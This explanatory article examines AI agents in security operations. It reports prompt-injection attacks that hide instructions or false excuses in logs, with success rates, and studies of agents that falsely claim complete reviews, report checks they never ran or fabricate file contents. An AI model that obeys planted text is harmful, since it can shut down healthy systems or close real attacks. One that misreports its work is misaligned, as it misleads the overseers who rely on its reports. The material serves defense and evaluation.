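Prompt injection is text planted in material an AI will read, written to make the AI follow an attacker's instructions. Most software can reduce the risk by not letting a model read untrusted text, but an agent responding to an incident has to read it. The evidence includes the phishing email, the names of the attacker's files and the commands the attacker ran, and logs record all of these in the attacker's own words.

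In OpenSec, every scenario includes planted text. Barnes counts a violation when an agent reads the text and then makes a tool call containing something that appeared only there, such as a domain name. The article gives separate rates for three types:

- Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions worked in 0% to 7.5% of episodes, depending on the model.
- Text that imitated normal security material, such as an advisory or a log entry, worked in 15% to 45%. Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, followed by Sonnet 4.6 at 42.5%. GPT-5.2 was at 25% and Sonnet 4.5 at 20%.
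- Attacks that used several steps or languages worked in up to 15% of episodes. Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of them.

The paper reports higher violation rates for all types combined, from 38% for GPT-5.2 to 78% for DeepSeek. Some of these violations may be harmless. Read literally, the definition would also count searching the logs to see whether anyone had visited a planted domain, which a careful analyst would do.

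In the paper, models that better resisted planted text weren't necessarily more restrained. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both acted in every episode and had similar false-positive rates, but DeepSeek's violation rate was twice as high. A SOC has to test separately for susceptibility to planted text and for lack of restraint.

An attacker can use planted text to make a responder shut down a healthy system, or to make a real attack look harmless. Canale tested the second use and found that fixed text giving the model orders almost never worked. Canale then used another model as the attacker, which rewrote its text after seeing each verdict.

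Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite initially kept 27 of the attack cases open, but the attacker got it to close 56% of them within eight attempts. With Gemini 4, the attacker succeeded in 17% of 24 cases on the first attempt, and up to three more attempts added no further successes. The text that worked gave a believable business reason for the activity, in a field that an attacker can normally fill in, and contained no instructions.

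Telling a model to treat log fields as data therefore doesn't solve the problem, because a false excuse in those fields can still mislead it. A fixed rule helped more. When the system let the model close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the alert's risk score was low, the attacks' success rates fell to 30% and 8%. In most failed attempts, the model also called the activity malicious, so an attacker who keeps trying is likely to attract attention.

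Records whose contents the attacker can't write are a better basis for containment. A sign-in service records an unfamiliar device whatever reason the intruder gives for using it. Before an agent blocks a domain mentioned in an email, ordinary code could check that a company machine has contacted it.

### Planning several steps ahead

Isolating a machine is only the start of a response. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) presents a method for planning the whole response. The method recommends actions, and a person carries them out.

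The method has three parts:

1. **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 68,000 examples of incidents paired with good responses. They built 500 of these from attacks on their own test network, and larger models generated the rest.
2. **Retrieval.** The system takes indicators of compromise, such as a vulnerability's catalogue number, from the logs. It looks them up in outside databases and adds what it finds to the model's input.
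3. **Lookahead.** The model proposes several next actions. For each one it simulates how the rest of the recovery might go, and the system picks the action with the shortest average recovery.

The simulation tracks six stages, each scored from 0 to 1: containing the attack, assessing its extent, preserving evidence, removing the attacker, preventing a repeat and restoring services. Recovery is complete when all six reach 1.

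One sample plan deals with ransomware on a Windows server. Staff disconnect the server and block its traffic to the attacker, then search the network for other infected machines. They sensibly copy the server's disk before wiping it, then upgrade the old operating system and restore the data from a backup. But the condensed plan in the paper also calls for wiping any other infected machines, and it mentions a copy only for the first server.

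**The bound on hallucination.** Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it leaves the expected remaining recovery time unchanged. Their argument has two parts. If at least one candidate action is useful, the lookahead is guaranteed to pick a useful one when

δ > 2ηJ(J′ + 1).

Here δ is the smallest reduction in recovery time that any useful action brings, and η is the model's largest total error in predicting an action's outcome, on a scale from 0 to 2. J is the longest expected recovery time, and J′ is the longest the model predicts. The result also assumes enough simulations for the averages to be accurate.

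The other part covers the case in which all N candidates are hallucinated, which has probability hᴺ if each is hallucinated with probability h. The researchers estimate h from n sample actions, and the probability that the true value is at least ε above the estimate is at most e^(−2ε²n).

For example, suppose 6 of 30 sample actions are hallucinated, which gives an estimated rate of 20%. With 99% confidence, the true rate is below about 48%. The chance that all candidates are hallucinated is then at most 11% with three candidates and about 1% with six. So a team can improve reliability by using more computing time, as long as the assumptions hold.

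These assumptions are very strong. If recovery takes 13 time units and each useful action saves one, η must be below 1/364, or about 0.003. A model would have to predict the consequences of every possible action almost perfectly, including how an unknown attacker's malware will behave.

The hᴺ calculation also requires h to be the same for every incident. Suppose the model completely misunderstands one incident in five and handles the others perfectly. The average h is still 20%, but all three candidates are hallucinated in 20% of incidents, not 0.8%. Generating more candidates wouldn't help, because they would all rest on the same misunderstanding.

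The definition of hallucination is a bigger problem for containment, since it covers useless actions but not harmful ones. Isolating a healthy payment server could lengthen recovery, and the proof doesn't allow for this. The method also minimises only recovery time, so the calculation excludes the loss F from a wrongful isolation. Hammar and colleagues note that a team could add such losses.

**Recovery times.** The researchers tested the method on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets, plus five false alarms. Each action counted as one unit of time, or two if it included unnecessary steps:

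| Method | Average recovery time (units) | Ineffective actions | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammar and colleagues | 13.46 | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, full size | 17.09 | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 12.3% | 4.2% |

The average was 22% lower than o3's and 17% lower than Gemini's. Help Net Security's *Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations* gives the gap to the best larger model as 22%, but that model was Gemini, so the gap was 17%.

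These units count steps rather than minutes, so disconnecting a server counts the same as copying its disk. In one of the paper's examples, containment takes about a minute and preserving evidence takes two hours. The figures show that the plans had fewer wasted steps, but a company wouldn't necessarily recover 17% sooner.

Training and lookahead contributed most. The average rose to 25.68 without training and 20.87 without lookahead, but only to 14.68 without retrieval. Lookahead is slow, though, and Hammar and colleagues plot planning times of hundreds of seconds per step, which grow with the number of candidates unless several graphics processors share the work. A responder should isolate an obviously infected laptop first, then use the planner to choose the next steps.

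Hammar told Help Net Security that operators should treat the suggestions as guidance and check them against the evidence. He also called fully autonomous incident response in the next few years "unrealistic". He may be right about a whole response, but products already carry out individual containment steps on their own.

### A product that acts without approval

Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption can contain devices and disable accounts without waiting for a person. It combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud services into one incident, identifies what the attacker controls and acts on it. Microsoft says these decisions use several types of model, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models. The system is more limited than an AI agent that chooses its own investigation steps, and probably easier to test.

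In 2026 Microsoft added automatic isolation of compromised machines to Defender, initially as a preview. Microsoft describes a case at QNET, a direct-selling company, in which a user opened a malicious file. Defender isolated the machine within 128 seconds of raising its first serious alerts, and the decision took 102 of those seconds.

This is one successful case that the vendor chose to publish, and the 128 seconds are counted from the alert rather than the break-in. According to Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker may have had up to 55 minutes on the machine. Microsoft reports no sign that the attack spread to other machines.

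Microsoft sets these limits on automatic action:

- **Confidence.** Defender acts only on detectors that are right at least 99% of the time, judged on real customer data. New detectors first run in an audit mode and then roll out gradually.
- **Scope.** Automatic isolation applies to workstations enrolled in Defender for Endpoint, and only to devices involved in the incident.
- **Duration.** Isolation ends automatically after a set time, and staff can release the machine sooner.
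- **Access.** An isolated machine stays connected to Microsoft's security services, so staff can still investigate it remotely. Customers can also let chosen services keep working.
- **Reversal.** Staff can undo every automatic action.

The 99% requirement is far above the 1.6% threshold for the example laptop. A vendor has good reasons to be stricter than the formula, since it doesn't know what each machine is for, and customers might turn the feature off after a few mistakes. But the stricter requirement means many worthwhile isolations have to wait for a person. The 99% figure also doesn't measure what share of attacks Defender stops.

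SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes a similar agent from another vendor, which acts on its own to contain high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts.

An attacker may try to use automatic containment against the organisation it protects. CSO Online (2026) reported in May that, according to a SANS Institute paper, an attacker could under some conditions use Microsoft's feature to disable all of an organisation's user accounts. Re-enabling each account might be easy, but staff can't do it while their own accounts are disabled.

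Limiting how many accounts the system can disable in an hour would reduce this risk, as would exempting one emergency administrator account. Microsoft allows exemptions but advises against them because they weaken the protection. That is good advice for ordinary accounts, but an organisation needs at least one account that can still undo the containment. It should keep that account's password offline and set an alert for every use.

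## Invented findings in incident reports

After responders contain an intruder, an agent can turn the ticket, the running record of notes and actions on the case, into a finished incident report in seconds. People who never saw the logs will rely on that report for months or years, so an invented detail matters even though it doesn't disconnect any machines.

### Who uses the report

Executives use an incident report to decide what to spend, lawyers use it to decide whom the company must notify, and auditors and regulators may later treat it as the official account. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) draws criteria for a good SOC report from published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. A good report has a clear conclusion, concrete next steps and a description of the effect on the business. It also states its assumptions and includes enough evidence for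 an outsider to retrace the investigation.

Suppose the report on the accounts clerk's case wrongly states that the intruder saw no supplier invoices, so the lawyers conclude that no supplier needs a warning. The SIEM deletes the sign-in logs after 90 days. When a supplier receives a forged invoice the following spring, the report is the only remaining record of the intrusion.

An error can also spread to later cases. Elastic's triage agents read analysts' reasons for closing recent alerts, so one wrong reason could make an agent more likely to dismiss a later attack.

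### Four faults

| Fault | Sentence in the report | What the ticket shows |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "The clerk has since completed security training." | Nothing about training |
| Omitted fact | "An intruder signed in, and staff reset the password." | The intruder also set up a rule forwarding invoices |
| Superseded guess reported as a finding | "A phishing email captured the password." | An analyst suspected this at first, then found no such email |
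| Claim of a check that nobody ran | "No other mailbox has the same forwarding rule." | Nobody searched the other mailboxes |

An omission from an incident report is harder to catch than an invented fact, which a sceptical reader can try to look up. An agent that falsely reports running a check does further harm, because a colleague who might have run it now has no reason to.

### Google's study of incident summaries

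In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested AI-written summaries on 18 security analysts at Google, 12 of whom had more than ten years' experience. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the tickets, without the final summaries, from 50 real incidents in 2022 and 2023. There were ten incidents each of cloud intrusions, cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing.

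Fifteen analysts read tickets and chose between the original human summary and one written by AI alone, labelled A and B in random order. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%), and in 79% of malware comparisons. They found factual errors in the AI summary in 89 comparisons (42%) and missing details in 73 (35%).

The AI's distinctive weakness relative to human writers was getting facts wrong. Analysts criticised the facts in human summaries only nine times (4%). They praised the AI in 87 comparisons (41%) for including relevant details, often ones that the human had left out.

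These are percentages of judgements. About four analysts judged each summary, so one bad summary could add several judgements to the total. The counts also come from analysts' written explanations, so they would miss any error that nobody mentioned.

Some of the errors were serious. One AI summary implied that security software had blocked malware before it ran, but the first stage of the malware had run. Another claimed that a project owner was working to improve security, which the ticket didn't mention. A third included a guess about how a key had leaked.

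**AI drafts edited by people.** In the next part, analysts wrote 67 summaries from scratch and edited 75 AI drafts. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.208). Analysts found editing easier than writing from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%. They corrected at least one fact in 59% of the drafts and changed a median of 27% of the text.

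Google reported a much larger saving in 2024, with AI drafts cutting the time per summary by 51%. The later experiment is better evidence because it had a control group. But its analysts had to read unfamiliar tickets, which probably took much of the time in both groups. An analyst who had just run the investigation might save more.

Finally, two other analysts compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%) and the original in 17 (11%). This result is weaker than it looks because staff wrote the originals during ordinary work, while study participants produced the edited drafts. It would have been fairer to compare the edited drafts with the 67 summaries that analysts wrote from scratch in the same study, but the paper doesn't report that comparison or count the errors that remained after editing.

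One analyst valued writing summaries because it made them check one last time whether they had followed up every line of investigation. A team that starts from AI drafts may lose that check without noticing.

### Why a model guesses

Analysts write notes while they work, so a ticket contains abandoned theories alongside facts. The clerk's ticket might include these:

- 10:05: Probably phishing. Checking her inbox.
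- 10:40: No phishing email. Maybe she reused a password?
- 14:30: Same address connected to the remote-access server at 08:55. Asking IT whether it was patched.
- 16:10: Password reset, forwarding rule deleted. Closing.

Nobody knows yet how the intruder got the password, although the remote-access server is the best lead. Nobody wrote this directly in the notes or explicitly withdrew the phishing theory. A model asked for a clean account of the cause can easily present one theory and leave out the uncertainty.

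With early versions of Google's prompt for summarizing tickets, the model had trouble picking out the latest information and drew conclusions from hypotheses. When a ticket was very short, the model made up most of the summary, so Google stopped using it for tickets under 200 tokens.

The study's prompt may have encouraged guessing too. It required two or three sentences covering what happened, what investigators discovered, what they did about it and the current status or next steps. It included an instruction to stick to facts, but none on what to write when the ticket had no answer. This could explain the project owner's imaginary security work, since the prompt called for next steps. Kramer and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The prompt also banned technical words and dates, which probably caused some of the omissions.

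In one case, an AI wrote in a draft that staff had closed a ticket because no action was needed, when they had actually closed it because they lacked the data to continue. The draft would reassure a reader, when the real reason was cause for concern.

### How often current models guess

Gemini 1.5 Flash is several generations old, and newer models may write much better summaries. AA-Omniscience, a factual quiz from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives a rough indication of how they handle missing knowledge. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

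The quiz's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. It is the share of those on which the model guesses instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis published these rates in autumn 2026:

| Model | Setting | Month | Guessed when it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum effort | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum effort | October | 50% |
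| Gemini 4 Carbon | High effort | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | October | 4% |

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not among all questions. If a model with a rate of 59% knows 60 answers out of 100, it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions. A model can have a low rate and still know little. In September, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

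The quiz is only indirect evidence about incident reports because it tests recall, while a report writer works from a ticket. A model that guesses at obscure facts might still copy a ticket accurately, and one that declines to guess might still merge two contradictory notes into a false statement. A team choosing a model would learn more by running each candidate on old tickets with known gaps and counting how often it fills them with invented details.

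### Claims of work that nobody did

An agent that investigates an incident can also misreport its own work. The best measurements come from software development, where researchers can compare an agent's report with a record of its actions.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate set of 339 such claims, 69% overstated what the agent's work had achieved, often after the agent had made real changes and run real tests.

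One agent ran a code checker, kept only the line giving the number of files checked, and reported "All clean" without seeing whether the checker had found errors. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed on the previous version. The same mistake during an attack could lead a team to believe that a vulnerable server was safe.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured false claims of complete reviews. They gave 12 models five reviewing jobs, including a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to describe what each review had covered. A file counted as read if the agent had read even one line of it. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread.

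Five of the models show how differently agents report such gaps. Each row covers 100 runs:

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Grok-4.6 made the fewest false claims but was the most likely to leave a gap in its review unmentioned. It would therefore rank first on a test that counted only false statements, even though more than half of its reports could mislead a reader. Across all 12 models, 80% of incomplete reviews were either described as complete or reported without mentioning the gap.

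The false claims also hid real problems. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. But it also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to state something it knows is false when the harm seems low.

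Digital Applied (2026) gives a second-hand account of Anthropic's June system card, in which Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), also a second-hand account, describes 886 sessions from Anthropic's internal use in which the related Mythos 5 model still skipped checks that would have taken very little effort and presented guesses as facts.

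Claude Fable 5 has a rate of 4.6% on one test and 39% on another. The tests measure different things, and Smyth and colleagues made their tasks long and demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. Incident work often involves the same kind of long, tedious search, so the 4.6% rate may not apply to it.

An agent can do a task well and still report on it falsely. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found false completion claims from all five models it tested, even in runs that passed every check. Agents can also misreport other people's decisions. According to *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents often skipped a feature by claiming that it had been waived, when nobody had approved this. In an incident report, an invented approval like this could mislead an auditor about who accepted a risk.

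### Linking claims to records

One remedy is to link each claim to the log record behind it. *Automated Post-Incident Policy Gap Analysis via Threat-Informed Evidence Mapping* (Oh, Yong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for post-incident reviews that links each weakness it finds in a company's security policy to log evidence and the relevant policy text. The paper tests the prototype on one simulated password-guessing attack and doesn't measure its accuracy, so it shows only that the approach is feasible.

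Ordinary code can check in seconds that every record linked in an incident report exists. This catches invented record numbers, but not real records attached to the wrong claim. For example, "staff reset the clerk's password at 10:20" might link to the record of a different employee's password reset.

Agents can misattribute real numbers more often than they invent them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numbers in research papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but came from the wrong experiment, measurement or run. A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these errors.

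The researchers built a stricter checker that also tests whether the text around a number matches its source. It certified 85 numbers, and people judged 78 of them (92%) to be properly supported. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and most of the others were traceable too. An incident team using a similar tool should therefore label a claim that fails the check "not verified" rather than delete it as false.

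Code can compare the account, machine, time and action in an incident report's claim with the same fields in the linked record. This would catch a claim that links to the wrong employee's password reset. It works less well for claims about causes, since no single record shows that a flaw in the remote-access server gave the intruder the password.

A claim that something didn't happen, such as "No other mailbox has the same forwarding rule", should link to the search behind it, including the query, the period and the mailboxes covered. If the program that runs the agent's tools keeps its own log of every search, code can flag a claimed check that has no matching entry. A matching entry doesn't prove the claim, since the search may have missed some of the evidence.

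The agent also mustn't be able to create the evidence it cites. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that couldn't download a file, so it made up the contents, saved them under the expected name and reported success. A link to that file would work even though the contents were invented, so links should point to the SIEM or another store that the agent can read but not change.

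A second model can check the claims that simple code can't. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares a report with the agent's recorded actions and looks for the kinds of error they had found earlier. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 60% when given only a general request to find unfaithful claims. Telling the checker what to look for seems worthwhile, although this comparison used software reports.

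A model that sees only the finished report is a much weaker check on invented findings than one that can also see the logs. Okada and colleagues' system rates reports against their criteria and suggests improvements, which could help with clarity and missing sections. But a checker that can't see the logs may rate a plausible invented finding as highly as a true one.

### Listing what is still unknown

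Links don't reveal what a report leaves out. A separate list of open questions can, and it also gives the model somewhere to put a doubt that would spoil a clean paragraph. For the clerk's case it might look like this:

| Question | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| When did the intruder sign in? | Established: 09:40 | Sign-in record |
| How did the intruder get the password? | Suspected: remote-access server | Connection at 08:55; IT has not confirmed a flaw |
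| Did the forwarded emails contain bank details? | Unknown | Nobody has read them |
| Do other mailboxes have the same rule? | Unknown | Nobody has searched them |

The questions should come from a fixed template. If the agent chooses them, it may not ask about the gaps it left out of its report. When Smyth and colleagues asked agents to describe the scope of their reviews, many left out the same gaps they had left out of their reports. A template will still lack any question its writers didn't think of.

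The list can also become useless if the agent, to be safe, marks everything as unknown. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave out real results. They suggest stating exactly what a check established and what still needs checking. A good entry for the clerk's case would be "40 of 310 mailboxes searched; no matching rule found; 270 not searched".

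Early notifications under the Cyber Resilience Act can be incomplete, so a company doesn't need to guess how an intruder got in to meet the deadline. It can report that it doesn't know yet.

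## How people check an agent's work when time is short

In most SOCs, the last safeguard against an agent's mistake is a person who checks the verdict, patch or report before anyone relies on it. How well this works depends on which decisions people keep for themselves and how much time they have for each.

### What analysts hand over

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few records of analysts using a language model during live investigations. It analyses 3,090 queries sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024 by 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' networks around the clock. eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, conducted the research jointly.

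About 31% of the queries were about commands, such as what a line of PowerShell does. Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. The researchers conclude that analysts use the model to understand evidence and make the decisions themselves.

That may be right, but the set-up also discouraged requests for verdicts. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, and the analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data, so it often wouldn't have had enough evidence to judge an alert. When an analyst asked what a command did, the model often pointed out suspicious behaviour as well, so analysts could get something close to a verdict without asking for one. The researchers had no data on whether the analysts checked the answers or reached correct decisions.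 The analysts were volunteers at one company, and one of them sent about 600 of the queries.

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tools, using 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work written between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 325 posts that described a use, 139 (43%) involved triage or incident response. But when people described tools they had already adopted, they mentioned scripts and queries (28%) or reports (26%) more often than triage and response (18%). Scripts, queries and reports are easier to check, and a mistake in them usually does less damage.

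Only five posts described giving a model full control over a type of task. In one, a chief information security officer had a system that isolated machines and disabled suspicious accounts by itself. Of the 47 posts that included an opinion on the tools' autonomy, 41 were negative. In ten posts, people complained about the work of checking, including one team that spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents.

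We can't estimate from five posts what share of SOCs allow full autonomy. The researchers couldn't confirm the posters' jobs, and a company that lets an agent disable accounts has good reason not to say so publicly. The posts are also getting old. In Kohgadai's 2026 survey, 43% of organisations let AI make at least some changes without prior approval.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. An analyst who isolates a healthy server on an agent's advice makes an error of commission. If the agent closes an alert about a real attack and nobody looks at it again, that is an error of omission, and a SOC that reviews only escalations can't catch it.

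Researchers have run few experiments on working security analysts, partly because the work is sensitive and access is hard to get, as *Cry Wolf* (2020) explains. Some of the better evidence on time pressure comes from medicine.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate in front of them. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI made substantial errors on about half of the images.

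The researchers counted a case as automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing, but the expert then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in roughly 39 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), although the AI improved accuracy overall.

Time pressure didn't make these cases more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports an average error in these cases of 19.42 percentage points without a time limit and 27.79 with one. The comparison covers only about 39 cases, so the difference could be due to chance. Also, nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 7% may be experts disagreeing with their own earlier estimates.

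In triage, how often errors occur matters more than how large they are, because an analyst either dismisses an attack or doesn't. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that a deadline makes experts accept wrong verdicts more often. However, a pathologist can check the AI's estimate by looking at the image again, while an analyst may have to run several searches, so analysts in a security operations center are probably more tempted to skip the check.

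Results from other fields are mixed. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people relied more on face-recognition software under time pressure. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found that people detected less under time pressure, and that a moderately reliable automated aid didn't help. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on automation less when time was short.

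Experts seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Lab results from novices may therefore overstate how often an experienced analyst would accept a wrong verdict from an agent.

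The security experiments also had conflicting results. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people without security expertise tended to follow a model's confident answers even when those answers were wrong. But the 57 computer science students in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* tended to disagree with security recommendations from an AI.

In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) used a task closer to real SOC work. Participants triaged a series of simulated alerts with an AI that was sometimes wrong. As the session went on, some accepted more of its advice and decided faster. Others saw it make a mistake early and kept overriding it even after it improved. Participants also accepted advice more readily when it was worded assertively.

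These patterns are believable, but the paper doesn't give the number of participants or the size of any effect. It also states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it's unclear how some people could have encountered errors earlier than others.

### Thirty-eight hours of review

AIDA, the multi-agent triage system, escalated 18.4% of the 1,247 alerts in ALERT-BENCH, or about 230. Reviewing them would take 38 hours at ten minutes each, and a full investigation usually takes far longer than that per alert.

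Suppose all these alerts arrive in one day and a single analyst has eight hours to review them:

| What the analyst reviews | Alerts reviewed | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations, at ten minutes each | 48 | 10 minutes |
| All escalations | 230 | 2 minutes 5 seconds |
| All verdicts, including dismissals | 1,247 | 23 seconds |

If the analyst spends ten minutes on each escalation, 182 are still waiting at the end of the day and would take another 30 hours. The same number may arrive the next day. Some teams respond by reducing the number of alerts. IT-Online, reporting what appears to be Kohgadai's survey, writes that 40% of respondents said their organisations had disabled detection rules, or considered it, because they couldn't investigate the resulting alerts.

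Two minutes is very little time to check an agent's work. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), 13 people, most of them new to intrusion detection, took an average of between 142 and 187 seconds to classify what appears to be a single alert. An experienced analyst might be faster, but Google's analysts needed 250 seconds just to edit an AI-written incident summary. In two minutes, a reviewer can read the agent's explanation but can't repeat its searches, so the decision depends mostly on whether the explanation sounds right.

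The reviewer also has little reason to expect a mistake. AIDA made 230 escalations, and 218 of them were attack alerts, so someone who approved every one without reading it would be right 95% of the time. Even a perfect reviewer would need 38 hours to find the 12 errors, more than three hours for each.

In a more ordinary queue, where one alert in 1,000 comes from an attack, reviewers would form the opposite habit. Only about one escalation in 13 would be real, so a reviewer who dismissed them all would be right 92% of the time while missing every attack. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites research showing that people become complacent about reliable automation when they juggle several tasks, and more so as their workload grows.

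Programmers who use coding agents have a similar problem. They can click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue." According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most of the commands are probably safe.

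Hyrax, a software blog, reports that in a test Anthropic ran, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate didn't fall.

Anthropic used these results to justify giving its own product more freedom. The 89% means little unless we also know what share of safe commands the classifier blocked. Programmers busy with their own work may be less alert than analysts who expect an attack. Even so, if people miss most dangerous commands when they only have to approve or reject them, an approval step could give a SOC very little protection.

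### Ways to divide authority

A team that can't review everything has to decide which actions need a person. Suppose each of the 230 escalations comes with a proposed containment action, and 20 of these actions are irreversible, such as wiping a disk. At ten minutes per review, the main options compare like this:

| Arrangement | What it protects against | Wait before the agent acts | Review time |
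|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every action | Any wrong action the reviewer notices | Ten minutes, plus the queue | 38 hours |
| Approval only for irreversible actions | Permanent loss of data or evidence | None for 210 actions; ten minutes plus the queue for 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Action first, with automatic undo | Long interruptions after a wrong action | None | Up to 38 hours, after the actions |
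| Limits set before the incident | Mass shutdowns and wrong actions on critical systems | None within the limits | None within the limits |

The best evidence for requiring human approval of every action is Canale's simulation, in which a security operations center contained nearly twice as many attacks when people reviewed every alert as when it acted automatically. But the simulation had 76 reviews a day, and its results don't show how reviewers would cope with 230.

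Analysts may also dislike sharing tasks with agents. In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts and found that they preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated. Nath and colleagues also point out that analysts learn to judge alerts by doing junior work, so if agents take over that work, fewer people will eventually be qualified to approve what the agents do.

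**Requiring approval only for irreversible actions** means reviewing 20 actions, which takes 200 minutes and leaves time to spot-check another 28. People may also pay more attention when an agent asks them less often and about bigger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. This is weak evidence, since users may reject a safe plan because they want something else.

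Reversible actions can still do serious harm, for example on a payment server, and the main danger is treating them as harmless. The list of actions that need approval should therefore name critical machines as well as types of action.

An agent could disable an account immediately, then automatically restore it after an hour unless someone confirms that the threat is real. This limits the harm from a mistake. But if the agent takes 230 actions over eight hours, or about 29 an hour, one analyst can review only six of them each hour. The other 23 would expire without review, and any real intruders using those accounts would regain access.

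A company could apply the automatic undo only where a wrong action would do a lot of damage. A payment server might reconnect after 15 minutes, while a laptop stays isolated until someone releases it. There is little evidence on how well any of this works. Microsoft's Defender puts a time limit on isolation, but in the case Microsoft published, at QNET, the isolation was correct, so the undo wasn't tested.

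A company can limit what an agent may do before an incident starts. For example, it might let the agent isolate employees' laptops but never a domain controller, and disable at most ten accounts an hour. This adds no delay to actions within the limits, but someone has to list the critical systems in advance and estimate roughly how much harm an outage of each would cause, since the threshold for acting depends on that.

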